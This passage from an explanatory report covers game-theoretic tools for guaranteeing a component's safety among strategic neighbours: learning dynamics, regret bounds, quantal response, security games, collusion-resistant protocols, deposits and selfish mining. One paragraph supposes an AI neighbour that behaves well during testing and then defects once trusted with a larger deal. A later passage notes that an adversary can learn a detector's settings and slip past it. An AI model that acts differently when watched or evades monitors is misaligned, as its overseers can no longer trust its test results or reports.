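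Each player's average payoff was the same as at the equilibrium, but payoffs in single rounds varied more. Sato and his co-authors conjecture that sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because an opponent could exploit any regular pattern. If they are right, improving the neighbours' learning wouldn't necessarily make them easier to predict.

Galla and Farmer, in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated the payoffs of two-player games with many actions. Depending on how the players learned and how their payoffs were related, play reached a single stable point, reached one of many, or became chaotic. The chaos could involve so many dimensions that play looked random. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* cites numerical work suggesting that chaos is typical, and *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016)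 relates such behaviour to the way volatile periods cluster in financial markets. But randomly generated games lack the structure of a real market, so a designer can't use these simulations to estimate how often a component's actual neighbours will be chaotic.

In the experiments in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs of people played games with three actions per player and one equilibrium, including a game in which theory predicted that learning would be unstable. Average play was close to equilibrium in every version, although the data contained strong cycles.

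### Optimistic learning

A small change to gradient play makes the spiral turn inwards. In *optimistic* gradient play, each player counts its latest gradient twice and subtracts the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1 × (2yₜ − yₜ₋₁), yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.1 × (2xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

The correction accounts for where the other player is heading. With it, the distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.61 times its starting value after 100 steps, instead of growing to 1.64 times.

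*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) proves that a similar change works for *multiplicative weights*, a rule that picks actions at random and makes an action more likely the better it has performed. In a broad class of smooth two-player zero-sum games, the players' actual strategies converge, not just their averages, as long as the learning rate is constant and small enough.

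Convergence can still be extremely slow. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports a proof that no fixed number of rounds is enough to bring this method close to equilibrium in every zero-sum game. A designer therefore has no general rule for how long to wait for the neighbours to settle. Convergence also requires both players to follow the optimistic rule, and the designer normally controls only one of them.

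### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Some guarantees don't need convergence. *Regret* measures how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight. Averaged over T rounds, player i's regret is

max over b of (1/T) × Σₜ [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)],

where aᵗ lists everyone's actions in round t, a₋ᵢᵗ lists the other players' actions, and b is a fixed action for player i. Suppose one market maker stays for six days out of ten and withdraws for four. The other would have earned 6 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 8 by always staying and 0 by always withdrawing. If it actually earned 5, its average regret is 0.3 a day.

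Multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate brings average regret towards zero at a rate of about 1/√T over T rounds, whatever the other players do. A component could use it to get a guarantee that requires bounded payoffs but no assumption about the neighbours' motives. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) notes that regret falls faster when all the players use an optimistic version. Each player's total regret can then stay below a constant in two-player zero-sum games and grow only logarithmically with T in other games.

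But regret holds the neighbours' actions fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted to a different strategy. If the funds North and South both sell fast every day, neither has any regret, although each would recover more if they could both keep selling slowly.

When every player has low regret, the record of play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution π over combinations of actions such that, for every player i and every fixed action b,

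E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)], with a drawn from π.

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution π and tells each player its part. π is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by deciding, before the draw, to ignore the mediator and always play some fixed action b. If π is the record of past play, in which each combination's probability is the share of rounds in which it occurred, this condition means that no player has positive regret. The record can therefore approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria while the players' choices cycle forever.

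Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is false. In Shapley's game, suppose a mediator draws one of the six pairs in the cycle, each with equal probability. Each player earns ½ on average and would earn only ⅓ by always playing the same number, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, which requires the players to choose independently.

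The definition also allows a lot of bad behaviour. Suppose both market makers stay on a share p of days and both withdraw on the rest. Each earns 2p on average. Always staying would earn 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is never more than 2p. Every p from 0 to 1 is therefore possible, so the seller cannot infer from the market makers' low regret how often they will be there. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an even stranger result, that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

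However, these equilibria are much easier to check than Nash equilibria. The conditions on π are linear, so for a game written out as a table, a linear program can quickly find the component's worst average outcome.

### Smoothness bounds

For some games, low regret guarantees a reasonable total cost. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, developed a general method for proving this. Let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost when everyone plays s, and C(s) the total. A game is *(λ, μ)-smooth*, with μ below 1, if for any two outcomes s and s*

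Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s).

On the left, each player in turn switches to its part of s* while the others stay at s. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Let s* be the outcome with the lowest total cost. If player i has no regret, its average cost is no higher than it would have been if it had always played s*ᵢ.
2. Adding this up over all players and applying smoothness in every round gives: average C ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × average C.
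3. Rearranging gives: average C ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

In a *linear congestion game*, players share links such as roads or data connections, and the delay on each link rises linearly with the number of users. Suppose a link has z users now and would have y in the best outcome. If any one of those y players switched to it alone, that player would find at most z + 1 users there, including itself. For whole numbers, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², so the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. If the best arrangement has a total delay of 100 milliseconds, the total delay for low-regret players will average at most 250 milliseconds, even if they never settle. Some small networks have an equilibrium this bad, so no smaller bound holds for all linear congestion games.

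The bound limits only the total delay, so most of that delay may fall on the component. The bound also requires every player, including the component, to have low regret. If the component always uses the same link, a designer can count its traffic as part of that link's fixed delay and apply the bound to the neighbours alone. The bound then doesn't cover the component's own delay.

### Good averages and bad moments

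Low regret can itself take a long time to arrive. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large population that uses multiplicative weights to choose between two routes. The same model could describe trading programs that divide their orders between two exchanges, with delays proportional to the number of orders. If x is the share of orders at the first exchange and the two are equally fast, the next share is

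x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(a(x − ½))),

where *a* increases with both the learning rate and the total number of orders. The equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best outcome. It is stable while *a* is below 8. Above that, too many programs leave the busier exchange at once and overload the other. When *a* is 11, the first exchange's share alternates between about 90% and 10%.

Each exchange still receives exactly half the orders on average, but the average delay is 64% higher, because it is proportional to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 instead of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. As *a* grows, the delay approaches twice the best possible value. If one exchange is faster than the other, the equilibrium split is uneven, and the shares become chaotic once there are enough orders.

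These delays exceed the smoothness bound for linear congestion games with very many small players, which is 4/3. The bound does not apply here because the programs have high regret. Any of them could have avoided the extra delay by staying at one exchange. A slower learning rate would stabilise this market, but Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any fixed rate, a large enough population is unstable again. If the rate shrinks over time, the bound eventually applies, but possibly only after a very long chaotic period, which may never end if the population keeps growing as the rate shrinks.

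Suppose a component's proof assumes that neither exchange ever handles more than 60% of the orders. That assumption fails in every round, but an analyst who looked only at averages would miss the failure because each exchange averages 50%.

Even after regret has become low, an average is the wrong kind of guarantee for a safety property, because a single bad moment can violate the property. Suppose the verified seller's contract requires it to recover at least 98% in every sale, and someone proves that it will recover 98.5% on average over 250 sales. It could still recover only 88.9% in ten of them if it recovered 98.9% in the other 240. If 98.9% is the most it can ever recover, the average does limit how often it can break the contract. Each sale that breaks it falls more than 0.9 points below the maximum, and the average shortfall is only 0.4 points, so the proof guarantees only that fewer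 than 0.4/0.9 ≈ 44% of sales break the contract.

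## Assuming limited rationality

If neighbours may never reach an equilibrium, a designer can instead measure how well they choose and write that into the contract. Experimental economists have several models for this. Each maps payoffs to choices, so a designer can still use it to predict what neighbours will do when the component changes the payoffs.

### Quantal response

In a *quantal response* model, players usually pick the better action but sometimes make mistakes, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The standard version is the logit rule. If action i has expected payoff Uᵢ, the player picks it with probability

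pᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ),

where the sum covers all available actions and λ is the player's *precision*. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response.

Suppose a market maker has agreed to keep buying near the current price while the verified seller sells. Honouring the agreement pays 10 and violating it pays 8. With a precision of 1, the probability of a violation is 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. But if the seller's predictable schedule lets the market maker profit by selling first, violating might pay 11. The probability of a violation then rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

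| | Violating pays 8 | Violating pays 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision 1** | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| **Precision 3** | 0.0025 | 0.95 |

In each row, the behaviour changed although the behavioural rule did not. A designer who had recorded only the 12% would have been badly wrong about behaviour under the new schedule. A designer who assumed the logit rule could have predicted the 73%, but only by also knowing that the payoff would rise to 11. This is essentially Lucas's remedy of estimating the response instead of the behaviour.

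The contract might assume that the market maker follows the logit rule with precision at least λ, and that a violation lowers its payoff by at least d. Each violation then has probability at most 1/(1 + e^(λd)), so the component's guarantee becomes probabilistic too. With d = 2 and independent choices, the chance of at least one violation in ten sales is at most 72% when λ = 1 and 2.4% when λ = 3.

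When several neighbours respond to one another, each one's mistakes affect the others' payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a *quantal response equilibrium* as a set of choice probabilities that are all quantal responses to each other. In the market-maker game, staying earns 3q − 1 more than withdrawing if the other maker stays with probability q. A symmetric equilibrium therefore satisfies

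q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(3q − 1))).

At precision 1 the only solution is q ≈ 0.80, and at precision 3 it is 0.997. At precision 4 there are three solutions, and in one of them each maker stays only 2.4% of the time. At lower precision, the other maker stays by mistake often enough that withdrawing is a poor choice, so this bad equilibrium doesn't exist.

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version singles out one Nash equilibrium in almost every game as the errors shrink to zero. In this game it selects the equilibrium in which both stay, but real players need not follow that path. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted quantal response equilibria to people and four language models. For one of the models, GPT-OSS, six of the games had more than one solution.

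The theory can also be too flexible to test. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that it can fit any behaviour in any game, even with strong restrictions on the players' errors. The logit rule is more specific, but one measurement isn't enough to test it. When the payoffs are 10 and 8, any violation rate below 50% is consistent with some value of the precision parameter. A designer has to change the payoffs and check whether the same precision predicts the new rate.

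### Counting steps of reasoning

Other models assume that players respond correctly to mistaken beliefs. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random or by some simple habit, and a level-k player best-responds to level k − 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which a step-k player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower steps. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of players who do k steps is

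f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average. They found that τ between 1 and 2 explained results from nearly 100 games, and suggested 1.5 as a general estimate.

The main example is a contest in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0, but the average in experiments is usually between 20 and 35. Step-0 players average 50, so step-1 players pick 33.3. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player thinks 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1, expects an average of 40, and picks 26.7.

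The natural assumption for a contract is a maximum number of reasoning steps. Suppose the verified seller always starts at noon. Level-0 traders sell at noon too, level-1 traders sell at 11:59 to get ahead of them, and level-k traders sell k minutes before noon. If nobody goes beyond level 3, the price at 11:56 is still undisturbed, and the seller can safely use it as p₀.

An average of 1.5 steps doesn't justify that limit. Under the Poisson distribution, about 6.6% of players do more than three steps. If 20 traders are drawn independently from this distribution, the chance that at least one sells before 11:57 is 74%.

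### Capping regret

A designer can also assume only that the neighbour's average regret is at most r, which limits how much payoff it loses through mistakes without describing the mistakes themselves. If honouring yields 10 and violating yields 8, each violation adds 2 to total regret, so a cap of 0.2 per round allows violations in at most 10% of rounds. If violating yields 11, each round of honouring adds 1 to total regret, so the same cap implies violations in at least 80% of rounds.

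The logit rule implies a cap of this kind. With two actions whose payoffs differ by d, the expected loss from mistakes is d/(1 + e^(λd)), which never exceeds about 0.28/λ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves a bound for any number of actions. The cap also covers neighbours whose mistakes follow a different pattern, but it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. In 100 rounds, all ten permitted violations could happen during the seller's ten-lot sale.

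Capping the loss from each decision would prevent that. The cap gives the neighbour the same kind of tolerance as an approximate equilibrium, but experiments with human attackers suggest that people often exceed it.

### Experiments with human attackers

In a *security game*, a defender chooses how often to guard each target, and an attacker sees those probabilities before choosing where to strike. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) reports that such games became standard after Los Angeles airport adopted a system called ARMOR, which assumed a perfectly rational attacker. PROTECT, a later system for US ports, was the first in the field to use quantal response.

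*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested these assumptions with an online game in which three guards protected eight gates. Players saw the probability that each gate was guarded, the reward for opening it if it was unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. The researchers first estimated λ from other players' choices and got 0.55, so people picked a gate worth 2 points less than the best one about a third as often as the best one. Older data gave 0.76. They then tested ten defences for each of seven sets of payoffs, and at least 80 people played each combination.

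The quantal-response defences earned significantly more on average than the defence designed for a rational attacker in six of the seven sets of payoffs. They beat the worst-case defence in all seven. About 67% of players didn't choose the gate that a rational attacker would have chosen. The logit rule predicts that same gate as the most likely choice, so it was no better at predicting a single gate, but it predicted the spread of choices much more accurately.

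The averages leave out the minimum result, which is important for a safety guarantee. Against individual players, the worst-case defence usually had the best minimum, as it was designed to.

The study also included COBRA, a defence that prepares for any choice within a fixed margin of the attacker's best option. The margin was 2 to 2.9 points, and the largest reward in the game was 10. COBRA therefore assumes that no single decision loses the attacker more than this margin, but 35% of players chose a gate outside it. In one game, COBRA left a gate almost unguarded because it offered attackers a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, but about 10% of players attacked it.

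Another method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker doesn't make the best choice. *Beyond Best Response* notes that MATCH can beat quantal-response defences when those defences use the wrong parameters. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* compared MATCH, over 11,102 games with 547 people, with a quantal-response defence that replaced expected payoffs with a fitted measure of what attracts attackers. The quantal-response defence did significantly better, though its advantage was smaller against security experts, who behaved more rationally than online workers.

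The precision measured in these games is hard to transfer to other settings. Players in the experiment by Yang and colleagues earned one cent a point, so a precision of 0.55 per point is 55 per dollar. If that figure applied literally to a trader choosing between two deals worth about $10,000 each, the trader would pick the one worth ten cents less only 0.4% of the time. The players also got no feedback until the end, so they had little chance to learn.

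### Predicting where poachers strike

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, applies similar ideas to poaching. It learns from patrol records how the chance of finding snares in each square kilometre depends on how far rangers walk there, and then plans patrol routes. It doesn't assume the logit rule.

*AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an eight-month test in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers patrolled 27 areas the model had rated as high or low risk, and found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports further tests in Murchison Falls, also in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The researchers chose areas with few past patrols and didn't tell the rangers which areas the model rated as risky. The table shows the number of patrolled square kilometres where the rangers found poaching.

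| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |

The first trial is weak evidence, because rangers walked about three times as far in each high-risk square as in each low-risk one. They found poaching more often per kilometre in the low-risk squares. The Srepok result is much stronger, since rangers covered similar distances in high-risk and low-risk squares. They removed over 1,000 snares there in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300, though the sanctuary also had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016.

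These trials show that the model could predict poaching in places rangers had rarely visited, but not how poachers respond once rangers keep visiting, which a contract would need. A claim that better planning increases detection by 30% comes from the model's predictions, not a field test. The researchers had up to 18 years of records for each park, but to evaluate the model they trained it on only three years at a time, because older data predicted less well. Conditions change as parks hire rangers, prices for illegal goods rise and logging alters the landscape.

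Attackers also learn from their own results. In *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) proposed a model, SHARP, in which past successes and failures affect where an attacker strikes next. A designer who uses SHARP must assume that the learning rule, rather than the precision, stays fixed.

### Colluders and arbitrary players

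The neighbours may also differ from one another. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) cites studies of Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which uploading brought no direct benefit. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, yet the top 1% of sharing machines supplied nearly half of all responses.

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, introduced a model with three types of participant:

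- *Byzantine* participants may do anything, because of faults, malice or unknown goals.
- *Altruistic* participants follow the protocol even when they would gain by departing from it.
- *Rational* participants depart from the protocol only if they gain by it.

Their protocols work as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine, even if all the others are rational rather than altruistic. If 30 colleagues back up one another's computers, up to nine of the machines can be Byzantine. The researchers built such a service, which could back up 100 MB to ten machines in under four minutes and could recover the data after three of them failed.

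The proofs assume that rational participants follow the protocol when they have nothing to gain by deviating, and that they don't collude. Anyone who colludes counts as Byzantine, so ten colluding friends among the 30 colleagues would exceed the limit.

Abraham and colleagues handle collusion separately. Let σ be a set of strategies, one per player, and uᵢ player i's expected payoff. They define two properties:

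- σ is *k-resilient* if uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ₋C) for every coalition C of up to k players, every joint deviation τ_C and every member i of C. No member can gain from the coalition's deviation.
- σ is *t-immune* if uᵢ(τ_T, σ₋T) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every set T of up to t players, everything they might do (τ_T) and every player i outside T. The t players can't harm anybody else.

A *(k, t)-robust* strategy combines these ideas: a coalition of up to k players gains nothing by deviating, whatever up to t other players do. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. Because k-resilience rules out a gain for even one member, it covers coalitions that compensate a member who loses. Brice's strong secure equilibria do not always cover such coalitions.

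Many games have no such strategies. The purchasing program's two suppliers both gain by agreeing to charge $13, so competition at $11 isn't 2-resilient. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* gives a simpler example in which each player picks 0 or 1. If everybody picks 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Everybody picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching to 1 together.

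Abraham and colleagues proved positive results for *multiparty computation*, in which players compute a result together from their private inputs without a trusted middleman. For example, ten firms could compute the median of their private price estimates. The bet on a token's price could then use that median instead of a pool's price. The table shows how many colluders such a protocol can tolerate when one other firm behaves arbitrarily.

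| Condition on n, k and t | Main extra requirements | Colluders tolerated (n = 10, t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3(k + t) | None | 2 |
| n > 3t + 2k | Firms want the result, and the designer knows their payoffs | 3 |
| n > 2(k + t) | Cryptography | 3 |
| n > 2t + k | Cryptography, firms want the result, and the designer knows their payoffs | 7 |

With cryptography, colluders may still gain a little, but the designer can make that gain as small as required. All four results assume that the firms would report truthfully to a trusted middleman if they had one, but a firm with money on the bet might not.

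Limits on k and t also work best when neighbours fail independently. If all 30 colleagues run the same backup agent, one bad update can make every machine Byzantine on the same day.

### How well the models fit language models

Recent tests support the general idea of quantal response. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six language models on matching pennies with unequal prizes. At a Nash equilibrium, a player's own prize doesn't affect how often it picks each side, because its choices only have to keep the other player indifferent. But all six models shifted their choices when their own prize changed, as players who follow the logit rule would, and the shifts were similar in size.

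Specific numbers are less reliable. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, studied seven LLMs in 1,855 games, including one in which players could bluff about a private number. The LLMs' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. Each LLM's past bluffing rate predicted its later choices at least as well as every equilibrium or quantal-response model they tried. They concluded that a fitted λ describes one LLM with one set of payoffs and isn't a stable measure of its rationality.

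Rewording the instructions also raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. In the logit model, GPT-4o-mini's shift is about as large as the shift in the market maker's violation rate when the payoff rose from 8 to 11 at precision 1. A contract that specified only payoffs and precision would not have accounted for the effect of rewording.

These measurements can also go wrong for mundane reasons. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to correct their first results because a length limit had cut off some models' answers and their software had silently replaced the missing moves with fixed ones.

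Limits on the number of reasoning steps look even less secure. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that the cognitive hierarchy estimate puts 90% of people between levels 0 and 3, and *CHBench* (2025) fitted language models with the same four levels. But when *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) told models how deeply their opponent reasoned, in tests up to level 10, most adjusted their own depth to match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell one level short above level 4, and gemma-4 tended to fail at levels 9 and 10. A model that stops at level 2 may therefore do so only because it expects its opponents to stop at level 1. If it expected the other traders to reason further, it could sell at 11:50, well before the seller records its starting price.

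### Neighbours that improve

People can quickly outgrow the measured limits. When the same group repeats the number-guessing contest, the average guess moves close to 0. *Cognitive Hierarchy* describes its model as a prediction for one-shot games, before players have had time to learn. A component that trades with the same neighbours every day needs a guarantee that holds after they have learned. An AI neighbour can also improve overnight, when its owner switches to a stronger model.

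A neighbour's improvement doesn't always hurt the component. In the market maker's agreement, higher precision makes violations rarer if honouring the agreement pays more, and more common if violating it does. If the designer can ensure that violating never pays more than honouring, the neighbour's precision measured today gives a bound on the violation rate that still holds if the neighbour becomes more precise.

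This reasoning can fail with several neighbours. The two market makers' payoffs are the same at every precision and are highest when both stay. But the equilibrium in which they mostly withdraw appears only at higher precision, so a designer who tested them at precision 1 would have found no sign of it.

A capable neighbour may also look less rational than it is. Suppose it earns 11 per round by violating an agreement and 10 by honouring it, but honours it for 100 rounds of testing. It gives up 100 in total, and a designer who knew the payoffs would attribute this to poor judgement. If the firm then trusts the neighbour with a larger deal, and the neighbour gains 500 by violating it once, it gains 400 overall. The risk is greatest under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, when the neighbour can predict how the firm will interpret the test but the firm can't predict the neighbour.

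## Making the assumption hold through rules, deposits and trading halts

A designer who can't rely on predictions of a neighbour can sometimes change what the neighbour is able to do, or what it earns by doing it. For the verified seller, whose proof fails when others sell ahead of it, there are three broad options:

- **Remove the action.** The exchange rejects orders that would move the price too far.
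- **Make the action unprofitable.** A market maker that breaks a promise to keep buying loses a deposit.
- **Detect the action in time.** A monitor notices an unusual price fall and switches the seller to a safer program.

Preventing the neighbour from taking an action works whatever the neighbour wants, but making the action unprofitable requires the designer to know the neighbour's payoffs. Detection helps only if the seller can still act safely afterwards.

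### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

*Mechanism design* is the branch of game theory about writing rules under which self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. The most robust rules give each player a dominant strategy, a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

Suppose the seller's firm auctions the whole holding to dealers by sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Let v be what the holding is worth to a dealer, and h the highest bid from anyone else. A dealer that bids v wins whenever h is below v, and earns v − h. Bidding more than v changes the outcome only if h is between v and the dealer's bid, and the dealer then wins at a loss. Bidding less changes the outcome only if h is between the dealer's bid and v, and the dealer then misses a profit. Bidding v is therefore a dominant strategy.

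If three dealers value the holding at 99.5%, 99% and 98.2% of its starting value, the seller receives 99%. The designer doesn't have to know what the dealers believe about one another or how many steps ahead they reason. But the 98% guarantee requires at least two dealers to value the holding at 98% or more. Collusion also lowers the price. If the top two dealers agree that only one of them will bid, the seller receives 98.2%. The dealers also have to trust the firm, which could enter a fake bid of 99.4% to raise the price.

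A mechanism can also fail because a player has an action the designer didn't think of. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem for AI agents. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a principal who doesn't know all of an agent's possible actions can do best by paying it a fixed share of the output. The result assumes that no action could severely harm the principal, so it excludes sabotage, which a safety guarantee has to cover.

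### Equilibrium design

Often the game already exists, and the designer can only add incentives to it. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, defined this problem for players who care about their long-run average payoff. An outside party, the principal, adds a reward κᵢ(s) to player i's payoff whenever the system visits state s. The rewards are whole numbers, and their sum over all players and states must not exceed a budget β. There are two versions of the problem:

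- **Weak implementation:** find rewards for which *some* Nash equilibrium satisfies the property φ.
- **Strong implementation:** find rewards for which at least one Nash equilibrium exists and *every* one satisfies φ.

Strong implementation requires an equilibrium to exist, so the principal can't succeed by leaving the players without a stable response. The weak and strong versions are both PSPACE-complete for LTL properties. For GR(1) properties, the weak version is NP-complete and the strong version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

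*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a small grid. Each robot has two equally short routes, and in some equilibria both robots keep meeting on the same middle square. The principal assigns each robot its own route and adds 1 to its payoff for each leg of a trip along that route. This raises each robot's average payoff per step from ½ to 1, so in every equilibrium the robots take separate routes. The rewards use 4 units of the budget, because each reward is counted once, however often a robot collects it. A principal who pays real money would have to keep spending 1 per step indefinitely.

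The two market makers need a different kind of reward. Each earns 2 if both stay, loses 1 if it stays alone and gets 0 if it withdraws. If the principal promises the first maker 2 for staying alone, that maker does best by staying whatever the other does, so the second maker does best by staying too. Both staying is then the only equilibrium of the one-day game, and the principal never has to pay because the first maker is not left alone.

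When the makers meet every day, this isn't enough, because they can still settle into staying two days out of three. A reward of 3 to either maker for staying alone rules that out. Each can then secure 2 a day by staying, which is what each earns when both stay, so in any equilibrium both stay almost every day. But a reward of 6 would bring the problem back, because a lone maker would earn 5 and the two could average 2.5 each by taking turns.

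Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the principal knows the whole game. If one maker has secretly bet on a price fall and earns an extra 3 by withdrawing, the reward of 3 no longer keeps it in the market.

### Deposits

A deposit punishes a violation instead of rewarding good behaviour. Suppose violating an agreement gains a market maker 3, which it keeps even if it is caught, and the probability of getting caught is 0.2. With a deposit of D, the average gain from violating is

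3 − 0.2 × D,

which is zero or less when D is at least 15. In general, the deposit must be at least the gain divided by the probability of detection. If every violation is visible in the trace, a deposit just above 3 is enough. For tacit collusion, which is hard to prove, it might have to be hundreds of times the gain.

A deposit of exactly 15 leaves the maker indifferent between keeping and violating the agreement, so under the logit rule the maker would still violate it half the time. A deposit of 25 makes each violation cost the maker 2 on average, which reduces the violation rate to 12% at precision 1.

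A deposit also deters less when checks come late. If nobody checks until the maker has had ten chances to violate, it can gain 30 and lose at most its deposit of 15. If the monitor wrongly accuses an honest maker in 1% of rounds, the same deposit costs that maker 0.15 a round on average, which may be enough to keep it away.

Deposits also bind only those who post them, so they can constrain a market maker that has signed an agreement with the seller, but not a predatory trader elsewhere in the market who has no such agreement.

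### Selfish mining

Bitcoin pays participants called *miners* to follow its rules, and for years people believed that the payment was enough to make them do so. Miners compete to solve puzzles. Whoever solves one adds the next block of transactions and earns new coins, and a miner's chance of success is proportional to its computing power. If two blocks follow the same predecessor, the chain forks, and miners are supposed to extend the longest branch and discard the other. The system's security depends on an "honest majority", meaning that miners with more than half the computing power follow these rules.

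Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a minority can earn more by breaking them. A group of miners, called a pool, does the following:

1. When the pool finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts work on the next one. Everybody else is still working on the old branch.
2. If the pool gets two or more blocks ahead, it waits until the others are only one behind and then publishes its branch. Its branch is longer, so everybody adopts it and the others' recent blocks earn nothing.
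3. If the others catch up when the pool has only one secret block, the pool publishes immediately. The two branches are now equally long. The pool extends its own, and so does a share γ of the other miners.

The pool wastes some of its own work, but the others waste proportionally more. The strategy pays for a pool with a share α of the total power if

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) < α < ½.

The last column of the table applies Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula to a pool with 30% of the power.

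| Share γ that joins the pool's branch | Minimum pool size | Rewards of a 30% pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| ½ | 25% | 32.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.1% |

Eyal and Sirer argued that γ could be close to 1 in practice, because a pool could fill the network with fake participants that relayed its blocks first. Above the minimum size, each member's income rises as the pool grows, so other miners have a reason to join until the pool has a majority and controls the currency. A proof that assumed an honest majority would still be correct, but the miners' incentives would undermine its assumption.

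They proposed that miners choose at random between equally long branches, which sets γ to ½ and the minimum pool size to 25%. Some pools were already larger than that in 2013. Detection was a weak alternative because a pool could learn a public detector's settings and adjust its behaviour to evade it.

Eyal and Sirer knew of no pool that had tried the strategy, and their model may overstate the incentive to try it. The model measures the pool's share of the coins, not their value, which might fall if people lost confidence in the currency. Also, the pool gains only after the network has made its puzzles easier to compensate for the wasted blocks.

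### Price bands and order caps

Exchanges can block some actions outright. In the United States, a *price band* prevents trades in a share at prices too far above or below its average over the previous five minutes. According to the official guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the limit is 5%, 10% or 20% for most shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

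A price band sets a minimum price for every trade, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy. The verified seller could get similar protection by refusing to sell any lot for less than 98% of p₀. This would guarantee only that each lot either sells for at least 98% of p₀ or stays unsold, which doesn't help a firm that needs the money today.

Order caps limit how much a trader can do at once. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that European rules require trading firms to apply price limits, maximum order sizes and limits on the number of messages. Some of these controls are hard blocks, which automatically stop an order that breaks a limit. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued the briefing partly because national supervisors had applied the requirements differently.

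A cap strict enough to protect the seller would be impractical. Suppose each lot sold lowers the price by 0.2%. The seller can absorb a price fall of 0.36% between its own lots, and its own order accounts for 0.2%, which leaves 0.16% for everyone else. The cap would therefore have to keep the other traders' combined net sales below one lot a minute. A looser cap on each firm would stop one very large predator, but not several smaller ones.

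### When a halt speeds up a fall

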